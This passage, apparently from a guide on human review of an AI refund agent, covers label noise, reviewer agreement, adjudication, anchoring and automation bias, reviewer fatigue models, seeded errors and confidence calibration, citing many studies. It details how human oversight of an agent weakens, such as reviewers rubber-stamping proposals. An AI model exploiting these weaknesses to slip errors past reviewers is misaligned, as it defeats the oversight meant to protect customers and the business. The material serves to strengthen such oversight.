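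Natarajan and colleagues prove that a learner can correct for random label flips if it knows how often each label is flipped. One of their methods amounts to moving the decision threshold. Suppose the shop trains a model to predict rejections. If a kind of claim is defective half the time, reviewers will reject it in 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 3% = 31.5% of cases. The model should therefore flag a claim as probably defective when the predicted chance of rejection passes 31.5%, rather than 50%. Without this adjustment, a catch rate below 50% would teach the model to approve even a claim type that is always defective, because reviewers would approve most examples of it. On one artificial dataset, the researchers' methods were still more than 88% accurate with 40% of labels corrupted.

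*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the equivalent correction for preference learning, where a flip means that the record has the better and worse letters the wrong way round. If *L* is the ordinary loss for a pair as recorded and *L*′ is the loss with the pair swapped, training uses

[(1 − *r*) × *L* − *r* × *L*′] / (1 − 2*r*)

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the correct labels. But dividing by 1 − 2*r*, where *r* is the flip rate, magnifies the remaining variation, so noisy labels are still less informative than clean ones. According to the guide, most real annotation has flip rates of 5% to 20%.

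The shop doesn't know what *r* is. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) divides existing methods into ones that assume a particular pattern of noise, which may be unrealistic, and ones that avoid this assumption by guarding against a worst case. *PLC-DPO* (2026) instead estimates from the training data whether each pair is clean, flipped or a tie. In tests that swapped 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of pairs at random, it did best of the methods compared at every rate, but random swaps are the least harmful kind of noise.

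Noise may also harm some kinds of learning more than others. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes an experiment that flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of annotators' answers about which of two preferences was stronger. As noise increased, the model's accuracy at picking the better response hardly changed, but the correlations measuring whether it had learned the strength of preferences fell. A business that only wants better letters can probably tolerate noise that would ruin a model of how serious each mistake is.

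### Why more data doesn't fix shared errors

Real mistakes tend to cluster in certain cases. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip rate for each case instead of assuming a single rate. It uses features such as the length of the responses, since longer ones are harder for people to judge. Similarly, a refund reviewer is more likely to miss a mistake in a claim with nine attachments than in a claim with one.

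As long as *r* stays below 50% for every kind of case, the learner can still find the right answer eventually. A wrong belief shared by reviewers can break this condition for one kind of case. Suppose express orders are 2% of the queue and every reviewer wrongly approves refunds of the express surcharge. If reviewers make no other mistakes, the overall flip rate is only 2%. But among express orders *r* is 100%, so 1 − 2*r* is −1 and the training signal is reversed. More data will only make the agent more confident that the surcharge is refundable. If the same reviewers label the test cases, the agent will pass the test despite this error.

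Reidsma and Carletta demonstrated this with a simulation. They generated 3,000 examples with known correct labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate human coders. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the examples and tested it on the other 1,000, against both the corrupted labels and the correct ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of coder agreement.

When the coders made random mistakes, the network was more accurate than its test score suggested. It had learned the real pattern, but its correct answers were counted as wrong wherever a coder had made a mistake. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and low-agreement data made its score too high. If the true pattern was very strong, this happened only when kappa was below about 0.55. With a weak pattern, it could happen even when kappa was above the traditional cut-off of 0.8.

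The simulation had five labels of roughly equal frequency, so those kappa values won't apply to a refund queue, but the difference between the two kinds of error should. "Approve" is also the sort of label that a tired reviewer overuses.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the cases on which two coders disagreed and testing whether one coder's label predicts the other's. That test doesn't work with approve-or-reject verdicts, because when two reviewers disagree, one's verdict always determines the other's. The shop can instead count disagreements by reason code, type of claim and reviewer. If 30 of 40 disagreements concern express orders, or the same person is the stricter one in 35 of them, the errors aren't random. These counts can't reveal a mistake that every reviewer makes, so someone who knows the rules well also needs to check a sample of cases on which the reviewers agreed.

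### Why measurement and promotion tolerate less

Random reviewer errors weaken a training signal, but they bias a measured rate. With the catch and false-rejection rates above, an agent with a 5% defect rate has 5.85% of its proposals rejected. If its defect rate drops to 1%, the rejection rate drops only to 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 3% ≈ 3.6%. A flawless agent would still have 3% of its proposals rejected. Reviewing more proposals would make the measured rate more precise but would not remove the bias.

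The figure of 5.85% is close to the true 5% because two errors nearly cancel. Of all proposals, 2% are defective ones that reviewers miss, and 2.85% are sound ones that they reject. These errors stop cancelling as the agent improves, which is when the shop most needs an accurate figure.

Suppose the shop wants the recorded defect rate to be within a fifth of the true one, without relying on missed defects and false rejections to cancel out. If reviewers never reject a sound proposal, they must catch at least 80% of defects. If they catch every defect, they can reject at most 1.05% of sound proposals when 5% of all proposals are defective, or 0.2% when 1% are. Few people are likely to be that consistent over thousands of refunds. The shop can instead measure the reviewers' error rates and correct for them afterwards.

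Two independent reviewers at any of these limits would have a kappa of roughly 0.8. So Krippendorff's cut-off is a reasonable screen for measuring a defect rate, although nobody derived it that way and it doesn't catch errors that the reviewers share.

A promotion gate has the same problem with more at stake. If the gate allows at most 1% of proposals to be wrong and reviewers falsely reject 3%, even an agent that makes no errors will fail on its raw record. If reviewers catch few defects, a poor agent can pass easily. Comparing two versions of the agent doesn't require such accurate reviewers. The recorded difference in error rates is the true difference multiplied by 0.57 in this example (the catch rate minus the false-rejection rate), so the better version should still score better given enough cases. That assumes reviewers are equally strict with both versions, which is easiest to arrange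 if they don't know which one they are judging.

### What each remedy costs and fixes

A single reviewer can be a poor guide to what reviewers as a group think. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, used ratings of ten aspects of a paper, such as originality and clarity, to predict the average score, from 1 to 10, that peer reviewers gave it. Their data covered 3,408 submissions to a machine learning conference. Predictions from one randomly chosen reviewer's ratings were off by 0.69 to 0.72 points on average. Averaging the ratings from all of a paper's reviewers, usually three or four, reduced the error to below 0.50.

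Part of that gap comes from the set-up. A language model extracted the ratings from the written reviews, and the researchers were predicting an average of the same reviewers' scores, which favours the pooled ratings. That average also isn't necessarily the right verdict on a paper. But theory would suggest a gap in this direction, since independent errors partly cancel when averaged.

Whether a majority vote does the same for refunds depends on the kind of error. With three independent reviewers, the false-rejection rate falls from 3% to 0.26%, because two reviewers seldom wrongly reject the same case. The share of defects caught rises only from 60% to 65%. If each reviewer caught 40% of defects, voting would lower that share to 35%. The shop can save money by asking for the third verdict only when the first two differ, which gives the same result with about 2.08 judgements per case instead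 of 3.

In adjudication, a senior reviewer settles those splits instead. The table assumes the senior reviewer is never wrong, so it shows the best results adjudication could achieve.

| Remedy | Judgements per case | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1 | 60% | 3% | 49% |
| One reviewer, senior checks every rejection | 1.06 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
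| Majority of three | 2.08 | 65% | 0.26% | 7% |
| Two reviewers, senior settles splits | 2.08 | 84% | 0.09% | 2% |

Checking every rejection improves training examples by far the most for the effort. It doesn't catch defects that the first reviewer approved, so it can't show how often the agent is wrong. Even full adjudication misses the 16% of defects that both reviewers approve, because those cases never reach the senior reviewer.

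Keeping only the cases on which two reviewers agree, as Rystrøm and colleagues did with their labels, may take less work. In the refund example, it would make 95% of the remaining rejections correct, but it would also discard 240 of the 500 defective proposals, probably including many of the subtle ones.

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method gets more out of the same verdicts by estimating how good each reviewer is. Their example used anaesthetists who had assessed the same 45 patients. For refunds, the method works as follows:

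1. Give each case a provisional probability of being defective, such as the share of reviewers who rejected it.
2. Treat those probabilities as true, and estimate the overall defect rate and each reviewer's catch and false-rejection rates.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each case is defective.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that Ana catches 90% of defects and falsely rejects 1% of sound proposals, while Ben and Carl each catch 50% and falsely reject 10%. Ana rejects a proposal that Ben and Carl approve, so a majority vote would approve it. But if 5% of proposals are defective, the odds that this one is defective are (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.90 / 0.01) × (0.50 / 0.90)², or about 1.46 to 1, a probability of 59%.

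The method doesn't require a senior reviewer, but it needs at least three people to review the same cases. Two reviewers produce four combinations of verdicts and so only three independent proportions, which are too few to determine a defect rate and four error rates. Three reviewers produce seven independent proportions, exactly enough to determine a defect rate and six error rates. The shop would still need many cases to estimate these rates well, since 200 proposals contain only about ten defects. The method also assumes that reviewers err independently. If most of them share a wrong belief about a rule, it will rate them as accurate and the one person who knows the rule as unreliable.

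A clearer rubric is the only one of these remedies that can correct a shared belief, and it improves every later verdict without adding any judgements per case. But it takes time to write. Rystrøm and colleagues had to define qualities such as realism and fairness for their survey of AI benchmarks. Two people labelled each of 54 papers, and the team examined disagreements and refined the definitions over three rounds. The published alphas still ranged from 0.48 for fairness to 0.73 for realism. Refund rules should be easier to define than either quality.

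Krippendorff warns that when coders discuss their interpretations or settle doubts by consensus, their agreement overstates how well other people could reproduce their verdicts from the written instructions alone. An alignment session is still worth holding, but the shop should measure agreement afterward on new cases, preferably with someone who didn't attend. I would fix the rubric before paying for extra verdicts, because more votes won't correct a misreading that the reviewers share.

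### When disagreement is worth keeping

All of these remedies are meant to produce one right verdict, but some cases don't have one. Suppose the rules allow "a reasonable partial refund" for cosmetic damage, and a customer sends a photograph of a scratched table. If six out of ten experienced reviewers would accept a proposed $40 and four would not, a majority label of "right" leaves out the disagreement. A model trained on all ten verdicts would learn to predict a 60% chance of approval. It could learn much the same from ten similar tables with one verdict each, so the shop can preserve the distribution without extra reviews, as long as it doesn't overwrite the minority's verdicts.

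That 60% is useful for deciding which cases a person should see, and it can also reveal a gap in the rubric. Artstein, a computational linguist, argues for studying agreement in detail because a single coefficient can hide differences between annotators and between easy and hard items.

The case against this is that a split verdict often reflects a mistake rather than a difference of opinion. In the example with 10,000 proposals, every case had a right answer, yet the reviewers split on 793 of them. About 30% of those 793 proposals were defective and the rest were sound. A model trained to treat them all as evenly balanced would have learned about the reviewers' mistakes and nothing about refunds. It is also unfair for two customers with the same scratch to get different refunds because different people reviewed their cases.

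An easy way to tell a slip from a real disagreement is to show each reviewer the other's reason after both have recorded their verdicts. If one of them says "I missed the delivery date", it was a slip, and the corrected verdict should become the label. If both stand by their answers, the shop can either write a rule that settles the question or decide that it is a matter of discretion and keep both verdicts. In either case, the original verdicts must stay in the record because the agreement figures depend on them.

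### What happened when lawyers trained classifiers

Lawyers have dealt with these problems for years. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, and there may be millions to search. Lawyers often label a sample as relevant or not, and a classifier trained on those labels sorts or ranks the rest.

Reviewers' labels are not very consistent. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, had two teams re-review 5,000 documents from an earlier, much larger review. The teams agreed with each other on about 70% of the documents, for a kappa of about 0.24. When one team called a document relevant, the other did so about 44% of the time. Both teams were also less strict than the original reviewers, marking 24% and 29% of the documents as relevant, compared with about 10% in the original review.

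Grossman and Cormack (2012) concluded that such inconsistency was mostly human error rather than a difference of opinion. That supports correcting disagreements in work with a written standard, such as refund rules, which are usually more definite than a legal request for documents.

Webber and Pickens (2013) tested how disagreement between reviewers affects a trained classifier in *Assessor Disagreement and Text Classifier Accuracy*. They compared classifiers trained by the person whose view of relevance counted with classifiers trained by someone else, and judged both by the first person's standard. Training on someone else's labels made yes-or-no decisions significantly worse. It harmed the ranking of documents less, but a lawyer would still have to read 25% further down the list, on average, to find as many relevant documents.

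This fits the theory fairly well. Random flips shrink the differences between documents without changing their order, whereas a stricter or more lenient labeller moves the cutoff between yes and no. Some of the 25% probably comes from real differences in what the two people considered relevant, and more labels from the second person wouldn't remove that part. For the shop, this suggests that ordinary review decisions are good enough to put the riskiest refunds at the top of the queue. The cutoff between paying and refusing should come from cases judged by the person responsible for the refund rules.

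### Required consistency by use

The derived entries assume that reviewers make independent mistakes and that each case has a right answer.

| Use | What reviewers need to achieve | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping mistakes | An 80% catch rate, if 5% of proposals are defective and the shop can accept 1% getting through | Derived |
| Training, with random errors | Fewer than 50% of labels flipped in every kind of case; 20% flipped requires about 2.8 times as much data | Derived |
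| Training on raw verdicts, with a 50% threshold | A catch rate above 50%, even for the hardest kind of defect | Derived |
| Training, with shared errors | No recognisable kind of case that most reviewers get wrong, whatever the kappa | Derived |
| Ranking cases by risk | Less than a yes-or-no decision needs, with no known minimum | Experiment on legal documents |
| Comparing two versions of the agent | The same error rates for both versions, and a catch rate above the false-rejection rate | Derived |
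| Measuring a 5% defect rate to within a fifth, uncorrected | An 80% catch rate with no false rejections, or at most 1.05% false rejections with every defect caught | Derived |
| Measuring a 1% defect rate to within a fifth, uncorrected | An 80% catch rate with no false rejections, or at most 0.2% false rejections with every defect caught | Derived |
| Passing a promotion gate on the raw record | A false-rejection rate well below the gate's limit, and a catch rate high enough to expose a bad agent | Derived |
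| Drawing research conclusions from coded texts | Alpha of at least 0.800, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions | Convention |
| Describing agreement as "moderate" or "substantial" | Kappa above 0.40 or 0.60 | Convention |

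## Does seeing the AI's answer spoil the reviewer's verdict as a label?

Most of the calculations so far assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. That is unlikely in an ordinary review queue, where everyone sees the agent's proposal before deciding. People's judgements tend to shift towards an answer they have already seen (anchoring), and people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's answers (automation bias). Two reviewers who both lean towards the same proposal will agree more often, even if neither has checked it more carefully.

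### How a shared suggestion raises agreement

The two reviewers from the earlier example each catch 60% of defects and reject 3% of sound proposals when 5% of proposals are defective. They agree on 92% of cases, and kappa is 0.28. Suppose that for a random half of the proposals, the agent adds an explanation so convincing that both reviewers approve without checking. They agree on all of those cases, so overall agreement rises to 96%, and kappa rises slightly to 0.30. But each reviewer now catches only 30% of defects, and the shop couldn't detect that drop from either measure of agreement.

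*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1993 project in which annotators marked the part of speech of each word. The annotators agreed on 92.8% of words when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. The 1993 team concluded that the corrected labels were more consistent and better.

Berzak and colleagues tested that conclusion with five students with months of experience labelling grammar. For each of 360 sentences, one student worked out the grammatical structure from scratch and another checked the result. Two more students each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that does the same task. The researchers then scored both parsers against all three sets of labels.

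| How people made the labels | Score of Turbo parser | Score of RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 82.29% | 82.05% |
| By correcting Turbo's output | 89.16% | 84.86% |
| By correcting RBG's output | 84.42% | 87.87% |

The parsers scored equally well against labels made from scratch, but each clearly beat the other against labels made from its own output. If the shop tested a new version of its agent on verdicts that reviewers gave while looking at the old version's proposals, the old version would have the same unfair advantage.

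The corrected labels were also somewhat worse. Where the sets differed, the fifth student ranked the options without knowing where they came from, and preferred the labels made from scratch 57% to 64% of the time. That comparison is slightly biased towards the from-scratch labels, because two people had worked on each of them. The loss in quality came mostly from answers that only one parser had given and a reviewer had approved. Where the two parsers agreed with each other but not with the from-scratch label, the student preferred each answer about equally often.

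*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a larger experiment with language models, in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, people read 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's suggested themes as plain text, as text marked "from AI", or as answers already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt in each group, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

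Annotators took longer with the suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Their labels moved sharply towards GPT-4's. The majority's labels overlapped with 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them. For labels that all five annotators chose, the overlap rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest for the highlighted answers.

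GPT-4 looked much better when the researchers scored it against those labels. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the model's labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds. The average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79, and for one theme, health education and support, it rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Conclusions about the conversations changed too. Annotators with text suggestions found 19 excerpts in which people based their decisions on data, compared with 4 for annotators without suggestions.

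The task had no answer key, so some of the shift could be improvement. The annotators were also crowdworkers interpreting ambiguous remarks, and staff who know the refund rules would probably have firmer views. But the experiment shows that five people can each review a label and still provide little independent evidence that it is right.

### Experts who followed wrong advice

Medical images have right answers, so researchers can measure the harm directly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories with help from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

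| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every reading came with a suggestion, so part of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping readers, not from wrong ones misleading them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. Still, even the very experienced readers got most of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong.

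Other studies of radiologists found similar effects but differ on who is most at risk. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers reviewed brain scans, some marked with false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these falsely marked scans unremarkable without the marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable either way, though each group contributed only 30 readings. By contrast, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study of older detection software that slightly helped the weakest readers find cancers but lowered the detection rate of the six most discerning readers by 14.5 percentage points. A shop therefore can't assume that its best reviewers are unaffected by seeing the AI's answer.

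Seeing the AI's answer can make a reviewer examine the evidence less carefully before deciding. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study in which the median reader found 71% of cancers overall but only 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was none. In those cases, the radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A refund reviewer who reads the AI's "no damage visible" may likewise only glance at the customer's photograph.

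### People who rejected good advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found the opposite tendency in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They gave an answer, received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

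On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. The researchers counted cadets as rejecting right advice in 44.4% of their trials and the public in 45.1%. They call this rejection algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

Those percentages seem to exaggerate the difference, because people who already had the right answer and kept it appear to have been counted as rejecting the advice. The AI's advice should have been right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, and the researchers counted 229 rejections of right advice. But cadets had answered 77% of the practice trials correctly. If they did equally well here, about 59 of their first answers were wrong in the trials with right advice, and they kept about 30 of those, or half. By the same estimate, they gave up about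 10% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. So cadets probably did reject good advice more readily than they accepted bad advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that someone may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5. They first rated each video without help, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with errors of at least two points, and 26 of these errors were valid for the analysis. The experts knew the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors.

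The reviewers disagreed with 44% of the planted false scores and 10% of the AI's good scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They seldom changed their own ratings, whether or not they agreed with the AI's score. They revised 17% of ratings when the AI was right and 21% when its score was a planted error.

Agreement between the experts still rose, from an alpha of 0.38 to 0.50. Their ratings also moved closer to the reference scores, even when those scores were based only on the unaided ratings, so the extra agreement didn't come just from copying the AI. But no group rated the videos twice without the AI, so some of the gain may come from practice.

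### What decides the direction?

The order probably explains much of the difference, because people seem to be drawn to whichever answer comes first, including their own. Schroeder's annotators and Dratsch's radiologists saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view, whereas the cadets and the video experts had already committed to an answer. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two arrangements directly in radiology. Participants who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

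Ignoring good advice can be as harmful to the refund decision as following bad advice. But it does less harm to the label, because the shop already has the reviewer's independent verdict on record. If a reviewer sees the proposal first and accepts it too easily, the shop has no independent verdict to use.

The effort of disagreeing also affects the verdict. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. Those who had to enter a correction for each rejection rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but also made fewer false rejections, so accuracy hardly changed. A refund form could have the same effect if accepting a proposal takes one click but rejecting it requires a reason and a new amount.

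People's attitudes to AI affected their accuracy even though every case in that experiment had a right answer. People who liked AI and automation missed more errors. Sceptics wrongly rejected more AI readings but were more accurate overall. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, and neither did making the first three AI readings all correct or all incorrect. That last result may not apply to people who have watched an agent get hundreds of refunds right.

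Labelling advice as coming from an AI seems to affect people less than one might expect. Schroeder and colleagues found that people accepted suggestions at similar rates whether or not they were told the source, and Roy and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians did equally badly with wrong advice whether they were told it came from an AI or an expert. The cadets responded more to claims about reliability. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that their adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way.

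### Fatigue and rubber-stamping

Some of the clearest figures on whether reviewers stop reading after approving hundreds of refunds in a day come from models of reviewers, not studies of people, though the effect is plausible.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a person who approves risky actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a fixed number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review until reliability reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending all 125 test actions for approval let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of the actions let 42% through. More review made the simulated system less safe, but Turan says this follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so the result is not evidence that people actually tire in that way.

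Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who isn't tired at all, only economical. The time needed to find a defect varies at random around an average of *m* minutes, so the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V* / *m*)

A missed defect takes *H* minutes to put right later, and a caught one takes *R* minutes to fix. The reviewer knows the defect rate *d* and checks for as long as is worthwhile. Checking is worthwhile only if *d* is above *d*₀ = *m* / (*H* − *R*). Above that point, the best checking time is *m* × log(*d* / *d*₀), which gives a catch rate of 1 − *d*₀ / *d* by the formula above. In Lijo's example, *m* is 5, *H* is 600 and *R* is 10, so *d*₀ is about 0.85%.

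| Agent's defect rate | Best checking time | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% |
| 0.85% or less | None | 0% |

A sensible employee therefore checks a better agent's work less closely. This may be the right way to spend working time, but it makes approvals less informative as the agent improves. A catch rate that the shop measured in the first month may be far above the actual rate a year later.

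Lijo also predicts that reviewers who trust an AI too much will work faster and let more errors through. An experiment supported this, but the reviewer was an AI model. When its instructions gave a tenth of the drafts' true error rate, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each document than when they gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of documents, compared with none at the true rate.

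Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest. The speedup could come from learning as easily as from waning attention, and ten tables are too few to show what happens over a full shift.

### Asking for a verdict first

Blind review is the most direct remedy, because an answer the reviewer hasn't seen can't anchor them. The reviewer sees the agent's inputs but not its proposal, and records a decision and an amount. The software then shows the agent's proposal, and the reviewer decides what to pay. The shop keeps both verdicts and uses the blind one as the label.

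The radiology experiment suggests that reviewers who answer before seeing the AI's advice are less swayed by it, whether the advice is good or bad. Blind review therefore gives cleaner labels, but not necessarily better refund decisions. Experts can still benefit from seeing the AI's answer afterwards. One video in the EduPanel experiment placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted this in their unaided ratings, but the AI system flagged it.

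Studies differ on whether reviewers take longer when they don't see the AI's answer first. The radiology participants took no longer when they answered first. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators needed about 50% more time to label the emotions in texts without a model's answers, and their agreement fell only slightly. The researchers went back to showing the answers because it was quicker. However, the test used only 40 texts, and stable agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were unchanged.

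The shop can review just a random sample blind. If a blind review takes three minutes instead of two, blinding a tenth of the queue adds only 5% to total reviewing time. The sample also lets the shop measure anchoring. If blind reviewers disagree with the agent on 8% of refund decisions and other reviewers reject only 4%, the visible proposal is probably influencing verdicts. A senior reviewer should settle the blind disagreements, because some will be the blind reviewer's mistakes.

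Blind review works for the refund decision and the amount, but not for the letter, because the reviewer could word the letter differently without the agent's draft being wrong.

The language-learning company Duolingo uses a similar order. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) describe how its annotators judge sentences before anyone considers a model's output. A senior expert then reviews some of the cases where the model disagrees with the annotators. The researchers chose this order to limit anchoring while still using the model to find overlooked cases, but they didn't test how much anchoring it prevented.

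### Choosing an answer instead of confirming one

An option that takes less work is to remove the approve button and make the reviewer choose between "full refund", "partial refund" and "refuse", as the Singapore evaluation tool described earlier does with its labels. This adds a click or two, and agreeing with the AI then takes as much effort as disagreeing. Beck's results suggest that reviewers would then reject more of the AI's answers, both rightly and wrongly.

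Requiring reviewers to actively enter or approve each label probably doesn't reduce anchoring much while the suggestion is still on screen. Some of Schroeder's annotators saw the suggested themes as plain text and had to select every theme themselves, but their labels still moved strongly towards the model's. Berzak's reviewers had to delete a symbol to approve each line, which was meant to stop them from approving passively, but their corrected labels still favoured the parser whose output they had started from.

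Hiding which answer is the agent's might help more. The shop could show the reviewer two proposals in random order, such as a full refund and a partial one, and ask which is right. Berzak's judges ranked unlabelled options in a similar way, though the experiment didn't test whether ranking reduces anchoring. The software would also have to produce a plausible alternative for every case.

In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), second opinions generally made people less likely to follow the AI's advice when it was wrong, but also more likely to reject it when it was right. In a press release from the radiology society RSNA, Dratsch suggests showing users the AI's probability for each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography experiment tested neither idea.

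### How many seeded errors does a catch rate need?

Seeded errors, the known mistakes that the shop plants in the queue, don't prevent anchoring, but they measure its most important effect. If the reviewers catch a share *c* of *n* seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*) / *n*)

For a catch rate near 60%, this gives:

| Seeded errors | Expected catches | 95% margin of error |
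|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 19 percentage points |
| 50 | 30 | 14 points |
| 93 | 56 | 10 points |
| 200 | 120 | 7 points |
| 369 | 221 | 5 points |
| 1,025 | 615 | 3 points |

About 93 seeded errors are enough to tell a 60% catch rate from 45% or 75%, but not from 55%. Reviewing them takes about three hours at two minutes each, but the wait is a larger problem. If the shop handles 300 refunds a week and seeds only 2% of the queue, so that reviewers don't start to expect mistakes, reaching 93 takes about 16 weeks. Getting the same precision for each of five reviewers would take five times as long.

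To test for fatigue, the shop could compare catch rates early and late in a shift. It would need about 170 seeded errors in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45%.

These calculations assume that the seeded errors resemble real ones. Beck's participants caught 82% of misread digits but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules. If the seeded errors were split evenly between these two kinds, the measured catch rate would be about 57%. If nine out of ten real errors were rule errors, the true rate would be only 36%. The best seeds are therefore copies of mistakes the agent has made, in the same proportions, with the customer's details changed.

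The errors should also be varied. The 44% catch rate in the EduPanel experiment comes from 312 verdicts on only 26 different errors. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points with 312 independent tests and 19 with 26. The actual margin is somewhere between the two, because an obscure error is likely to fool several people.

Someone also has to check the seeds. Dong, Lin and Lee planted 34 errors and discarded 8, either because expert opinion on the right score was unclear or because spotting the error required outside knowledge. The shop must also ensure that an approved seed never triggers a payment or enters the training data. Telling staff that some proposals are tests, without saying which, is fairer than secrecy, although it may make them more alert than usual.

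Seeded errors can't be used to estimate the false-rejection rate. For that, the shop needs proposals that a senior reviewer has confirmed are sound. If the rate is near 3%, the shop would need about 1,120 of them to estimate it to within one percentage point.

### Tracking decision times and rejection rates

The review log already contains decision times and rejections, so monitoring them takes little extra work beyond the privacy precautions discussed earlier. Decision time is a poor guide to quality. Beck's participants spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they judged correctly and on those they judged wrongly. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower participants were somewhat more accurate in a model that allowed for age, attitudes and other factors. Extreme times are still worth investigating, because a reviewer who decides in three seconds can't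 have read nine attachments.

A reviewer's rejection rate is informative only if the software assigns cases at random, since someone who gets all the easy refunds should reject fewer. Even then, a short run of approvals means little. The reviewers in the running example reject 5.85% of proposals, so a given reviewer would approve 50 in a row by chance about 5% of the time. A run of 100 deserves a closer look, because it would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

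A normal rejection rate doesn't show that a reviewer is careful. Someone who catches only 30% of defects but rejects 4.6% of sound proposals also has a rate of about 5.85%. If staff know their manager looks for low rates, the easiest response is to reject a few more refunds, whether or not anything is wrong with them. The shop would do better to use unusual times and rates to decide who gets extra seeded errors and blind cases, and to judge reviewers' accuracy only on how they handle those cases.

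## How do review labels calibrate confidence scores and automated judges?

The shop can use blind reviews and seeded errors to find out how far to trust its reviewers. It can then use their verdicts to check the agent's confidence scores and an automated judge, both of which are cheaper than human review.

A model's own confidence score is often far too high. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models answer 1,000 exam questions with images and estimate the probability that each answer was right. All eight were overconfident on average. Even Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated model in a parallel test on text questions, had an accuracy 10 percentage points below its average confidence, and the largest gap was 60 points. But answers with higher scores were generally more accurate, so the scores were still informative.

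### Turning a score into a probability

Suppose the shop has a verdict on whether each of 4,000 proposals was right under the refund rules, and assume for now that every verdict is correct. Of these proposals, 200 (5%) are defective. The shop first groups the proposals by score and compares each group's average score with how often the agent was right.

| Score | Average score | Proposals | Defective | Actually right |
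|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 99.5% | 2,000 | 20 | 99% |
| 97% to 99% | 98% | 1,000 | 40 | 96% |
| 93% to 97% | 95% | 600 | 60 | 90% |
| Below 93% | 90% | 400 | 80 | 80% |

In every band, the agent is wrong twice as often as its score implies.

The next step is to fit a correction. The simplest one replaces each score with the accuracy of its band, so that 98% becomes 96%. A smoother one, called Platt scaling, fits a curve. If *s* is the raw score and *p* is the corrected probability that the proposal is right, the curve is

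log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* × log [*s* / (1 − *s*)]

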